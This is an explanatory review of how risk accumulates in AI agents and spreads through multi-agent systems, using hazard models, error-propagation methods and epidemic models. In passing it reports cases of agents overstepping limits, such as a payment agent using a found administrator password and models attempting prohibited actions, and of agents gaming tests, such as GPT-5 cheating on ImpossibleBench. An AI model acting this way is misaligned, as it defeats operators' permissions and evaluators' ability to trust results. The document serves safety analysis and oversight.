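*State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes that an agent's actions may move the system into a risky state, which may then make the agent more likely to act riskily again. The paper describes both effects with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the chance of reaching each new state depends on the current state and the action taken. The paper tested the idea in an experiment based on traffic monitoring and found that this feedback did amplify risk.

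Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing harm at each step in a normal state and a 5% chance in a risky one. At each normal step, it also has a 2% chance of entering the risky state, which it never leaves. Among runs that have not yet caused harm, the average chance of harm is 0.1% at step 1, 0.8% at step 10 and 1.8% at step 50. By step 50, 47% of runs have caused harm. A tester who measured only the first step and assumed the chance of harm stayed constant would have predicted 5%.

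In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) estimated probabilities of this kind from 357 traces of a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. They assigned each step to one of five risk levels based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level, "mild", had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, and an agent one level higher had a 97% chance. In system administration and code debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every level.

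The figures for communication tasks are probably too high. The labelling system relied mostly on which tools the agent used and could not check, for example, whether the agent had removed personal details from an email before sending it. All 100 research and communication traces counted as violations.

Pooling the four types of task also gave a misleading result. Agents at the mild level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 30% at the "critical" level, two levels higher. Mild states were more common in communication tasks, which nearly always ended in a violation. Within each type of task, risk rose with the level. Mixing tasks in this way can also make hazards seem to fall with task length, so a retailer should estimate hazards separately for routine and disputed refunds.

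Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent would eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised indefinitely. This follows from their model, in which only a violation ends an episode permanently. Real episodes also end when the agent finishes the job or gives up, and either outcome removes the chance of later harm.

### Competing ways for a run to end

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, includes these other endings. Suppose the payment agent has to send a refund, but the customer's bank keeps rejecting it. Each attempt has one of four outcomes:

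- **Approved completion:** the agent pays the refund by a permitted method.
- **Safe stopping:** the agent reports that it cannot pay, or hands the case to a person, and does nothing more.
- **Scope escape:** an action has an effect outside what the operator approved, such as a payment made with an administrator's password that the agent found in a shared folder.
- **Continuation:** none of these happens, and the agent can try again.

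If the agent tries the administrator's password and the payment system rejects it, the run continues because nothing outside the approved scope has happened yet.

Let s, g and e be the probabilities of completion, safe stopping and escape at each attempt, given that the run is still going. Their sum, h, is the probability that the run ends at that attempt, so it continues with probability 1 − h. To escape on the third attempt, for example, the agent must continue twice and then escape, which has probability (1 − h)²e. Adding up the chances for every attempt up to a limit of K gives the cumulative incidence of escape:

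F(K) = e + (1 − h)e + (1 − h)²e + … + (1 − h)ᴷ⁻¹e = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

As K grows, the term in brackets approaches 1 and the risk approaches e/h, the share of endings that are escapes. Bouke notes that the formula is standard in statistics. The new part is the choice of endings and the use of attempts as the measure of exposure.

If each attempt has a 5% chance of completing the task (s), a 1% chance of stopping safely and a 0.1% chance of escape, then the chance that an attempt ends the run (h) is 6.1%. The total risk of escape can never exceed 0.001/0.061, or about 1.6%, however many attempts the agent makes. If the task is impossible, s is zero and this limit rises to 0.001/0.011, or about 9.1%. If the agent also never stops, the risk approaches 100% as it makes more attempts.

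| Attempts allowed | Task possible, agent can stop | Task impossible, agent can stop | Task impossible, agent never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.96% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 9.1% | 63% |

The chance of escape per attempt is 0.1% in every column. The other ways a run can end hardly affect the overall risk when the agent has few attempts, because most runs are cut short anyway, but they affect it a great deal when the agent has many. A test on tasks the agent can complete may therefore greatly understate its risk on impossible ones.

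The risk of escape under a given limit on attempts depends on the size of the hazards as well as their ratio. If completion and escape each have a probability of 1% per attempt, and there is no safe stopping, the risk over ten attempts is about 9%. If each has a probability of 10%, the risk is about 45%.

### How many attempts to allow

The same formula can be turned round to find the largest number of attempts that keeps the risk within a chosen tolerance, ε. That number is

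ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

With the hazards in the example and a tolerance of 1%, this is ln(0.39) / ln(0.939), or 14.96, so the operator can allow 14 attempts. The risk is 0.96% after 14 attempts and just over 1% after 15. If the tolerance were 2%, the operator would not need a limit, because the risk never exceeds 1.6%.

The limit is very sensitive to e, the probability of escape per attempt. If e were 0.2%, the limit would fall from 14 attempts to 5. If e were 0.05%, no limit would be necessary, because the risk would stay below 0.83% however long the agent tried. Distinguishing such small probabilities takes a lot of testing. Even if testers saw no escapes in 1,000 independent attempts, e could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would allow only three attempts.

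### The agent's part and the environment's part

Bouke splits the hazard of escape into two factors, e = ab, where a is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope and b is the probability that the environment lets the action take effect. If the payment agent tries the administrator's password on 1% of attempts and the password works 10% of the time, e is 0.1%. An agent that tries it on 0.1% of attempts has the same e if the password always works.

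Halving either a or b halves e. Developers mainly influence a through training and instructions, while operators mainly influence b through permissions, passwords and isolation. In the example, halving e removes the need for a limit on attempts, but doubling the probability of safe stopping only raises the limit from 14 to 16. Safe stopping matters more when the task is impossible, because it is then the only harmless way for the run to end.

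A low escape rate may come from a cautious agent or a secure environment, and testers can tell which only if they record blocked attempts. Bouke cites an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. An operator who counted only the successes would have missed half the runs in which the model tried.

The split describes what happened in a particular setting, and a is not a fixed trait of the agent. An agent may try more forbidden routes after the permitted ones fail, or fewer after the system blocks it. Bouke makes a related point about ImpossibleBench, a test that coding agents can pass only by cheating. Allowing GPT-5 to flag a task for a person cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. The rate could have dropped because the model stopped more often, but the new option may also have made it less inclined to cheat.

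### What the limit assumes

The limit of 14 attempts assumes constant hazards, but the evidence on long tasks and risky states gives reason to doubt this. Suppose e rises from 0.1% to 0.5% at the sixth attempt and stays there, perhaps because the agent has run out of permitted options. The limit then falls to six. The short formula no longer applies, but analysts who know how the hazards change can still calculate the risk by adding up the chance of escape at each attempt.

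Estimating the hazards from traces also requires a limit on attempts that the designers fixed in advance. If supervisors cut off runs that look dangerous, the remaining runs will make the agent look safer than it is. Bouke treats such interventions as another way for a run to end, with its own hazard. Telling the agent its limit may also change the hazards. On its last attempt, it might take a risk it would otherwise avoid, so figures measured with a limit of 14 might not hold with a limit of 50.

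Finally, testers and engineers must define an attempt the same way. If testers define it as one complete try at the payment, and each try takes five tool calls, a limit of 14 attempts allows 70 tool calls. An engineer who applied the limit to tool calls would stop the agent during its third try. The 102 evaluations that Bouke audited used 17 different units, and none was published with everything needed to estimate the full model.

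### Twenty agents with 14 attempts each

Suppose the retailer runs 20 payment agents with these hazards on separate refunds and allows each one 14 attempts. The risk per agent is 0.96%. If the agents are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − 0.0096)²⁰,

or about 18%. If their escapes may be related, for instance because the agents share a model or can all find the same exposed password, the limits that hold under any dependence put it between about 1% and 19%.

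Twenty agents allowed 14 attempts each have 280 attempts in total, but a single agent allowed 280 attempts would have only a 1.6% risk of escape. On average, the single agent makes about 16 attempts before it finishes, stops or escapes. The 20 agents make nearly 10 each on average, and one agent finishing its refund does not stop the others, so together they make about 192. At a 0.1% chance of escape per attempt, the expected number of escapes is 0.19 for the group and 0.016 for the single agent.

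The two arrangements would carry the same risk if every attempt had the same hazards and the first agent to finish, stop or escape ended the run for all of them. Their risks would also be equal if the tasks were impossible and the agents never stopped, because then only an escape could end a run early. In that case, both would have a 24% risk of at least one escape.

Communication between the agents could change the hazards. If one agent discovers how to format a payment so that the bank accepts it, and tells the others, their chance of completion rises. If it reports that the bank is offline, they may stop sooner. If it shares the administrator's password, they may be more likely to try it and more likely to succeed. The expected number of escapes among the 20 agents is 0.19. Doubling the chance of completion would lower it to 0.15, while doubling the chance of escape would raise it to 0.38.

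Bouke proposes an experiment to test whether 20 agents that share their findings behave like one agent with 20 times the attempts. It would compare groups that share findings with groups that don't, giving each group the same total number of attempts. If the sharing groups escaped more often, their messages would be adding risk beyond what the number of attempts could explain.

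## How does one agent's error reach the next?

An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still produce a wrong result if it receives a wrong message. If the intake agent writes $900 instead of $90, the payment agent may copy the figure correctly and overpay by $810. This is error propagation, in which one agent's error passes into the work of agents that use its output. Researchers usually study it by drawing an episode as a directed graph. Each output is a point, and an arrow runs from one output to another if the agent that wrote the second had read the first. In the refund team, one arrow runs from the intake summary to the checker's decision, and another from that decision to the payment.

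An agent's confidence in its own work is a poor guide to errors that began with another agent. *Lost in Communication*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested pairs of agents in which one relayed the other's reply. The two agents' uncertainty was only weakly correlated, even when the relayed content was held fixed. The payment agent could therefore be sure that it had entered $900 correctly, even though the intake agent had been unsure of the figure.

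### The noisy-OR rule

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, add the risk an agent inherits to the risk it creates. Let u be the probability that an agent makes an error of its own. For each sender, let r be the probability that the sender's output is wrong, and α the probability that the agent accepts that output if it is wrong. The agent's output is right only if it makes no error of its own and accepts no wrong message. Its total risk is therefore

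1 − (1 − u) × (1 − α₁r₁) × (1 − α₂r₂) × …,

with one factor for each sender. The rule is called noisy-OR because any one cause is enough to produce an error (the "OR"), but a wrong message has this effect only some of the time (the "noise").

Suppose the intake agent makes an error of its own on 5% of claims, the checker on 2% and the payment agent on 1%. The checker accepts 60% of wrong summaries, and the payment agent acts on 90% of wrong decisions.

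| Agent | Own error rate | Inherited risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 5% | None | 5% |
| Checker | 2% | 0.6 × 5% = 3% | 1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9% |
| Payment | 1% | 0.9 × 4.9% = 4.4% | 1 − (0.99 × 0.956) = 5.4% |

The payment agent's total risk is more than five times its own error rate. Halving that error rate would lower the total only to 4.9%, while training the checker to accept 20% of wrong summaries instead of 60% would lower it to 3.7%.

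Liu and colleagues give an example in which three agents send answers to a summarising agent. The problem asks how many hours each of four painters works if each paints for three-eighths of each day for three weeks. The answer is 189, but two agents divided this by four and got 47.25. The summarising agent accepted their answer and rejected the third agent's correct one. It put its own uncertainty at 10%. Adding the risk from the messages it had accepted raised the estimate to 46.9%.

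### Estimating how readily agents accept errors

The acceptance probability α is the hardest input to measure, because nobody knows during an episode which messages are wrong. Liu and colleagues asked each agent to score how far it adopted each message. They later checked the messages that were wrong and found that receivers had repeated the error in 5% of cases with the lowest adoption scores and 97.3% of cases with the highest.

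An agent with access to better evidence may still accept a wrong message. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which receivers had enough evidence to answer correctly, and only the message from another agent varied. The receivers still shifted towards the other agent's specific wrong answer. Some cited the correct evidence but still adopted the wrong conclusion. A checker with access to the original receipt may therefore still have a high α.

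Researchers usually judge risk estimates by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the estimates rank the outputs, so halving every estimate would not change it. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that the estimates are calibrated.

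On final answers, the noisy-OR rule improved AUROC by a median of 7.3% over the agents' own uncertainty scores. In one pipeline answering medical exam questions, AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791. Most of the benefit came from knowing that an earlier agent was uncertain. The acceptance scores contributed little. When Liu and colleagues compared the rule with a version that assumed every agent accepts everything, the scores added 0.015 or less to AUROC in eight of nine settings.

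### Predicting errors before any message

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agents Speak*, apply the same rule before the agents exchange any messages. Their system, HalluProp, uses the task, each agent's role description and the topology to estimate each agent's own risk and the chance that each link passes on an error. Its average AUROC was 0.846 in tests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two small open models, all now old. With GPT-3.5, ignoring the links lowered the AUROC from 0.848 to 0.669. The researchers had given some agents vague or misleading role descriptions, so risky agents may have been easier to spot than in a carefully configured team.

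Agents that reply to one another create a loop, so their risks can't simply be calculated in order from the first agent to the last. HalluProp starts with each agent's own risk and applies the rule repeatedly. Its AUROC was 0.785 after one round and 0.846 after three, then barely changed. Liu and colleagues avoid loops by treating each new message as a separate point on the graph, but they can add a message only after an agent has sent it.

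Both systems also assume that errors from different senders arrive independently. Suppose the payment agent reads the intake summary as well as the checker's decision, and accepts half of the wrong summaries. The rule now gives it a risk of 7.8%. The correct figure is 6.5% if each link passes on errors independently, because a single intake error often arrives by both routes and the rule counts it as two separate errors. The rule overstates the risk here, but it can understate it if, for instance, a misleading document makes an agent more likely both to make its own mistakes and to accept those of other agents.

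### Can a worse sender make the receiver safer?

Under the noisy-OR rule, raising a sender's risk never lowers the receiver's. Each factor (1 − αr) shrinks as the sender's risk r grows, which raises the receiver's risk unless α is zero. A receiver can still be safer than its sender. In the refund example, the checker's risk is 4.9% and the intake agent's is 5%, but if the intake agent's risk doubled to 10%, the checker's would rise to 7.9%.

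Real agents may not behave this way. If the intake agent lists a $90 kettle at $90,000, the checker may notice the absurd price, reopen the receipt and find that the customer's name is wrong too. If the price were wrong but plausible, the checker might not reopen the receipt.

The rule also implies that no message can bring an agent's risk below its own error rate, so cutting all its incoming links could never raise that risk. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested a related change by cutting the outgoing links of the agent with the highest estimated risk. Average accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 67.6% when they kept the links and told that agent to be cautious and check facts. They suggest that cutting links may remove useful information, although the cautious instructions may also have improved the agent's own work.

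Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), learns two effects for each exchange, one for when the sender was correct and one for when the sender was wrong. Either effect can raise or lower the receiver's risk.

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of r/(1 − r), which is 0 for a risk of 50% and about −2.94 for a risk of 5%. Let b be the log-odds of error estimated from the receiver's own uncertainty. Let c be the change in log-odds if the sender was correct, and w the change if it was wrong. Since nobody knows which applies, the method weights them by the sender's estimated risk, r. For one sender, the receiver's log-odds are

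b + (1 − r)c + rw.

With several senders, the method adds a pair of terms for each. It then converts the total, x, back to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and uses the result as the sender's risk for the next exchange.

Suppose the checker's own uncertainty implies a risk of 5%, and a correct summary has no effect (c = 0). If the checker copies the summary, a wrong one adds 2 to the log-odds. If it challenges the summary and reopens the receipt, a wrong one subtracts 1.

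| Intake agent's risk | Checker copied the summary | Checker challenged the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.3% | 4.1% |
| 80% | 20.7% | 2.3% |

In the right-hand column, a worse sender lowers the receiver's risk, which the noisy-OR rule cannot represent.

Averaging log-odds only approximates the checker's risk. The exact method calculates the risk in each case and averages the two probabilities. With a sender risk of 20% and a checker that copies, the exact result is 9.6%, while averaging log-odds gives 7.3%. Ganguly and colleagues derive an upper limit on this discrepancy, and the limit is about 3 percentage points in this example. The discrepancy is largest when the two effects differ greatly and the sender's correctness is uncertain.

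### How well IE-Prop works

Ganguly and colleagues trained the method on traces in which they knew whether each agent was right. Its inputs are the task, both agents' roles, the sender's message and the receiver's reply, so it can assess an exchange only after the receiver has answered. They tested teams of four agents in three topologies: sequential pipelines, fully connected teams in which each agent sees all earlier outputs, and hierarchies in which a fourth agent combines three specialists' separate answers.

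The teams answered school mathematics, medical exam and web-based questions. Adding information about the exchange raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average over a baseline that used only the receiver's reply. In sequential teams, carrying risk forward through several agents raised AUROC further, by 0.03 according to the paper's abstract and by 0.024 (from 0.631 to 0.655) according to its detailed results. The method could also detect errors by agents whose sender had been right. When sequential teams answered medical questions, AUROC on these cases ranged from 0.68 with the smallest model to 0.88 with the largest.

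IE-Prop's advantage over PropUQ-MAS is less certain. On the mathematics and medical questions, PropUQ-MAS scored higher in 12 of 54 comparisons. Nine of those 12 were among the 18 comparisons with the largest model, so the two methods were even on that model. On types of question that IE-Prop had not seen in training, seven of nine comparisons showed no clear difference.

All the agents used small models from one family, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). With the smallest model, IE-Prop's scores on medical questions ranged from 0.490 to 0.533, about the same as guessing. These tests don't show how the method would perform with the far more capable models that businesses now deploy.

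IE-Prop can have a good AUROC even when its learned effects don't match their labels, so its success also doesn't prove that agents correct one another. Ganguly and colleagues tested the labels by giving the system correct information about which senders were right, and then the opposite. If the effects matched their labels, the correct information should have given better predictions. It did in the sequential teams, but it made little difference in the fully connected ones and gave worse predictions in the hierarchies. Extra training made the effects match their labels in all three topologies but barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

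### What happens to false claims along a chain

Tracking individual claims gives more direct evidence about correction. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and every earlier answer. The researchers split the answers into single factual claims, compared these with reference facts and had a language model judge how well supported they were. Each answer received a hallucination score from 0 (best) to 1. The score combines measures of similarity and support, so 0.3 does not mean that 30% of claims are false.

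They summarise a chain with three metrics. Suppose the scores of three successive agents are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.33.

| Metric | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Relative propagation | Change from one agent to the next, divided by the earlier score | −25%, then +10% |
| Cumulative deviation | Last score minus first score | −0.07 |
| Amplification factor | Last score divided by first score | 0.825 |

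An amplification factor below 1 means the score fell along the chain. The factor differs from harm amplification, which compares the deviation across a whole system with the deviation in the agents that were tampered with. The factor can also fail to show a late deterioration, like the one at the third agent here.

In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, an amplification factor of about 0.64. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of about 0.84. But factual accuracy, measured separately, also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. What happened to individual claims helps explain why both could fall at once.

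| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error persisted | 21.3% |
| The error became less serious | 19.4% |
| The agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became more serious | 7.3% |
| The agent distorted or needlessly removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Errors became less serious or were corrected much more often than they grew. Deleting information can also improve the score without making the answer more useful. If the intake agent's summary leaves out the purchase date, it can't get the date wrong, but the checker may need that date to apply the 30-day refund rule.

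These averages don't separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of changing models. The published figures imply that GPT-5.3 was always the first agent in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 the second and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct the third. The third agent's average score is identical to LLaMA's overall average, and LLaMA produced exactly one answer for each three-agent chain. The fall could therefore be partly due to having a better-scoring model in the last position.

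In a separate test, Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order of the three models. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 had scores of 0.326 and 0.338, so the last model clearly mattered. GPT-5.3 still had lower, and therefore better, scores at the end of a chain than at the start, where it averaged 0.418. This suggests that the earlier answers helped as well.

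### Predicting a workflow from its agents

The agents in that study mostly produced their own errors. Inserting a known error gives researchers more control, because they can compare runs with and without it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, use such comparisons to predict how a whole workflow will respond. Their method, Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), has four steps:

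1. **Run each task twice.** One run is clean, and the other contains an inserted error, such as a wrong date. Everything else stays the same.
2. **Measure the difference at each agent.** A judge model compares the agent's inputs in the two runs, and then its outputs. It scores each difference from 0 to 1 for four types of error: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.
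3. **Fit a response for each agent.** One set of weights describes how the inserted error and earlier agents' outputs change the agent's input. A second set describes how the changed input alters its output.
4. **Combine the responses along the workflow.** For a new task, REPA measures only the initial difference, then applies each agent's weights in turn to predict the difference in the final answer.

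One type of error in the refund team is an altered receipt, which changes the intake agent's input by 0.8. The intake agent passes on 90% of the change it receives, the checker 50% and the payment agent 80%. The predicted change in the payment is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.29, which is 36% of the original change.

When an error reaches an agent by several routes, the contributions add up. If the payment agent also reads the intake summary, and 30% of the change in that summary reaches its input directly, the predicted change in the payment rises to 0.46. A designer can use this calculation to estimate how much error the payment agent picks up by reading an unchecked summary.

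The weights in REPA can't be negative, so a larger change upstream never leads to a smaller predicted change downstream. REPA resembles the noisy-OR rule in this respect. It can represent a checker that removes half of an error, but not one that becomes more careful when the error is obvious.

### How well REPA predicts

Yu and colleagues tested six kinds of workflow, including pipelines, votes and debates, on questions that require facts from several documents. They used three Qwen models, with 9 billion, 14 billion and 122 billion parameters. The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the test conditions in the same order as the measurements and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. REPA scored between 0.83 and 0.85 with the three models. Direct regression, which predicts the final change directly from the initial one, averaged 0.47.

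Knowing how each agent responds helped REPA a great deal with ranking, but only slightly with predicting how large the change would be. Its average error in predicting size was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression.

The same gap appeared on ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas. The average rank correlation was 0.81, but the average size error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. From questions about DNA to questions about photosynthesis, REPA's correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.82, while its error rose from 0.02 to 0.39. A retailer could use this method to choose between two designs for its refund team, but not to forecast losses.

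Researchers can also use fitted responses to help locate a fault, by subtracting the inherited part of the change in an agent's output. When Yu and colleagues disabled agents in six workflows, the midpoint of the accuracy range they report was 0.17, compared with 0.32 for the healthy system. Restoring the original instructions of the one agent that REPA selected raised the midpoint to 0.31. In a separate test, REPA found the source of a fault 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only for local changes. The fault in that test was always in the first agent, so the result is weak evidence of how well REPA finds faults in other agents.

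### One misled agent or a misled team

Yu and colleagues also measured how much inserted factual errors reduced the accuracy of final answers. When the error was in the shared input, every agent that read that input saw it, and accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent saw the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate on clean inputs but still lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow, when the error was in the shared input.

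An error in the shared input reaches every agent directly, so the larger losses are not all due to propagation. The test with one misled agent comes closer to measuring how errors spread through messages. In the refund team, a forged receipt that all three agents read could do far more damage than a misreading by the intake agent, even if the checker is good at catching bad summaries.

The workflow also affected how much an error in the shared input reduced accuracy. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages widely, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with a feedback loop. Because the mesh was more accurate on clean inputs, testing only on those would have made it look like the better choice.

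### What REPA's number means

REPA's susceptibility score measures how much the final answers change relative to the size of the inserted change. To estimate the probability of failure, an analyst would also need to know how often such errors arise in normal use and how often a change of a given size makes the final answer wrong.

A team that is less susceptible to an error can still pass on more error overall if the error occurs more often. Suppose one refund team passes on 60% of an intake error and another passes on 30%. If the first team's intake agent makes errors on 1% of claims and the second team's makes errors of the same size on 4%, the second team will pass on twice as much error. REPA also predicts no change when nobody inserts an error, so it leaves out mistakes that agents make unprompted, which the noisy-OR rule includes through u.

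A change in the final answer is not always harmful. The clean run may itself contain a mistake, which the change might even correct. Both runs can also give wrong answers that differ, such as refunds of $200 and $300 on a $90 claim, and REPA would still record a difference between them.

### How reliable are the judges?

REPA uses a language model to measure these differences, so that model's errors affect both the fitted responses and the results used to test them. Yu and colleagues checked their judge, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, on 200 pairs of answers by comparing its scores with the average of scores from GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation, which reaches 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical. The correlation was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucinations. Between the two reference models, it was 0.93 for factual errors and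 0.75 for hallucinations.

No people took part in this comparison, so it shows only that the three models agree with each other. They could all be missing the same errors. The check also doesn't cover the scores behind REPA's correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, which came from an older procedure. In that procedure, the judge received information about the inserted error along with instructions not to treat it as evidence, but the information may still have influenced its scores.

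Other studies rely on judges in similar ways. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge medical reasoning steps without a known answer, and people agreed with it on 46 of 50 examples. With so few examples, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. In the study by Ganguly and colleagues, the model that produced each medical or web-based answer also extracted the conclusion from it, and ordinary code then compared that conclusion with the correct one. Extracting a conclusion is a more limited job than judging correctness, but a misread conclusion would still produce a wrong label.

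Even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort estimates of how often errors spread. In the refund example, the checker is wrong on 61% of claims where the intake summary is wrong. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent. Because only 5% of intake summaries are wrong, about two-thirds of the summaries it flags as wrong will be correct. It will flag the checker's decision on only 27% of the claims with flagged summaries, so errors will seem to spread less than half as often as they do.

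A judge that repeats its mistakes can have the opposite effect. If it wrongly rejects a true statement in the intake summary, it may reject the same statement again when the checker repeats it, and the analysis will record a propagated error where there was none. Testers can measure both problems by having people label a sample of linked messages instead of isolated ones. Some errors don't require a judge. For example, ordinary software can compare the amount on the receipt with the amount in each agent's message and find the step where $90 became $900.

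## When does a fault spread through a whole population of agents?

In a pipeline, an error can travel no further than the last agent. Agents that keep exchanging messages or files can pass the same error around, and each agent that adopts it becomes a new source. Researchers have used epidemic models to work out when such an error spreads and when it dies out.

### Epidemic models of agents

An epidemic model of a fault sorts agents into states. A susceptible agent has not adopted the fault, an affected agent has adopted it and can pass it on, and a recovered agent has dropped it. Some models add an exposed state for agents that have received the fault but not yet acted on it. Recovery may not last, because an agent that loses its record of the correction can adopt the same fault again.

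The model has two rates. The transmission rate, β, is the chance that an affected agent passes the fault to a given contact in one round of messages. This β is unrelated to the β in the common-cause model. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an affected agent drops the fault in one round. The reproduction number is the average number of other agents that one affected agent directly affects before it recovers. If it is above 1 while nearly all agents are susceptible, the number of affected agents tends to grow.

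Suppose the retailer has six refund agents that share notes after every round of claims. One of them wrongly notes that gold-card customers can get a refund without returning the goods. Whether this error spreads through the group and persists depends on β, δ and which agents read each other's notes.

### Deriving the growth condition

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow the probability sᵢ that agent i has adopted a false claim. Its value in the next round is

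(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − (1 − βsⱼ)(1 − βsₖ)…],

with one factor in the square brackets for each agent whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that had already adopted the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that had not, and now adopts it from at least one contact. This is the noisy-OR rule again, applied in every round.

Early on, all the probabilities are small. The factor (1 − sᵢ) is then close to 1, and the square brackets are close to β times the sum of the contacts' probabilities. The next value is therefore roughly

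(1 − δ)sᵢ + β(sⱼ + sₖ + …).

The contact matrix, A, records who reads whom. It has a row and a column for each agent, with a 1 where the row's agent reads the column's agent and a 0 elsewhere. Applying the rough formula to every agent, round after round, multiplies the probabilities by the same matrix each time. In the long run they grow or shrink by a factor of (1 − δ) + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the contact matrix. The fault grows if this factor is above 1, which means that

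βρ(A) > δ.

ρ(A) is the average factor by which the number of routes through the network multiplies with each extra step. If all six agents read one another, a note has 5 routes of one step, 25 of two steps and 125 of three, so ρ is 5. In a two-way star, the hub can reach five workers, but each worker can reach only the hub. The number of routes therefore multiplies by five every two steps, and ρ is √5, or about 2.24. In a one-way pipeline, no route is longer than five steps, so ρ is zero.

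With a β of 0.1 and a δ of 0.3, the three networks compare as follows.

| Network of six agents | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Long-run factor per round | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all | 5 | 0.50 | 1.20 | The fault grows |
| Two-way star | 2.24 | 0.22 | 0.92 | The fault dies out |
| One-way pipeline | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | The fault dies out |

Growth slows as susceptible agents become scarce. In the full model, the fault levels off in the all-to-all network with about 36% of agents affected at any time. In a small group, the fault may also die out by chance. If every transmission and recovery is independent, the first agent has a 30% chance of dropping the false note before any other agent adopts it.

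### What the threshold misses

The pipeline's ρ is zero no matter how readily its agents accept errors. If each accepts 90% of the errors it receives, an error by the first of six agents has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of reaching the last in a single pass. The pipeline can therefore pay a wrong refund after one pass even though ρ is zero, because the threshold concerns only whether a fault can sustain itself over many rounds.

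The route-by-route calculation of Yu and colleagues is better suited to workflows that end after a fixed number of steps. It also accounts for where the error enters, which ρ ignores and which can matter a great deal. In a star-shaped team built with the software framework LangGraph, Xie and colleagues found that a false claim reached every agent when planted in the hub, but had an average infection rate of 9.7% when planted in a worker.

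### More links or more messages?

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) tested how the number of links between agents affects spread. They gave six copies of the model grok-4.3 36 fictional tasks and made one copy assert a wrong answer. An average of 0.67 neighbours adopted that answer when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. In each setup, a third of the agents that received the answer adopted it, so it spread further only because it reached more agents.

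The one-third figure comes from the design of the test. Each agent's instructions stated how reliable its own source and the other agent were. The model followed these ratings in all 420 decisions, and two of the six sources were rated lower than the misleading agent.

In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, 20% of the other agents adopted the wrong answer when agents had two links, and 33% did when they had four or five. With five links, every agent heard the wrong answer at once and decided only once, so it could not spread further and did not take over, despite a first-generation figure of 1.67.

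Adding links doesn't always increase the risk. If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, doubling its contacts halves the messages each contact receives from it. Niu and colleagues prove that, under this limit, the number of links doesn't affect whether a fault spreads among equally susceptible agents.

Having few links also makes mistakes harder to catch, because agents need to compare answers to find them. In one illustrative calculation, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and vote with their neighbours. They need at least 16 links each to reach 90% accuracy, but a false claim dies out only if they have fewer than 25 each. If they adopted false claims twice as readily, a false claim would die out only with 12 links or fewer each, so no number of links would meet both requirements.

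In a group of this size, the chance of an outbreak rises gradually around the threshold. Niu and colleagues simulated the 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven became affected. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with a reproduction number of 0.64 and in 19.6% of runs with a reproduction number of 1.20.

### How well does the model fit?

Xie and colleagues first fitted their model to the spread of a meaningless codeword among five agents over five rounds. The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed share of agents repeating the codeword. But they chose two parameters, β and δ, to fit only four points on each curve, so the close fit is weak evidence for the model.

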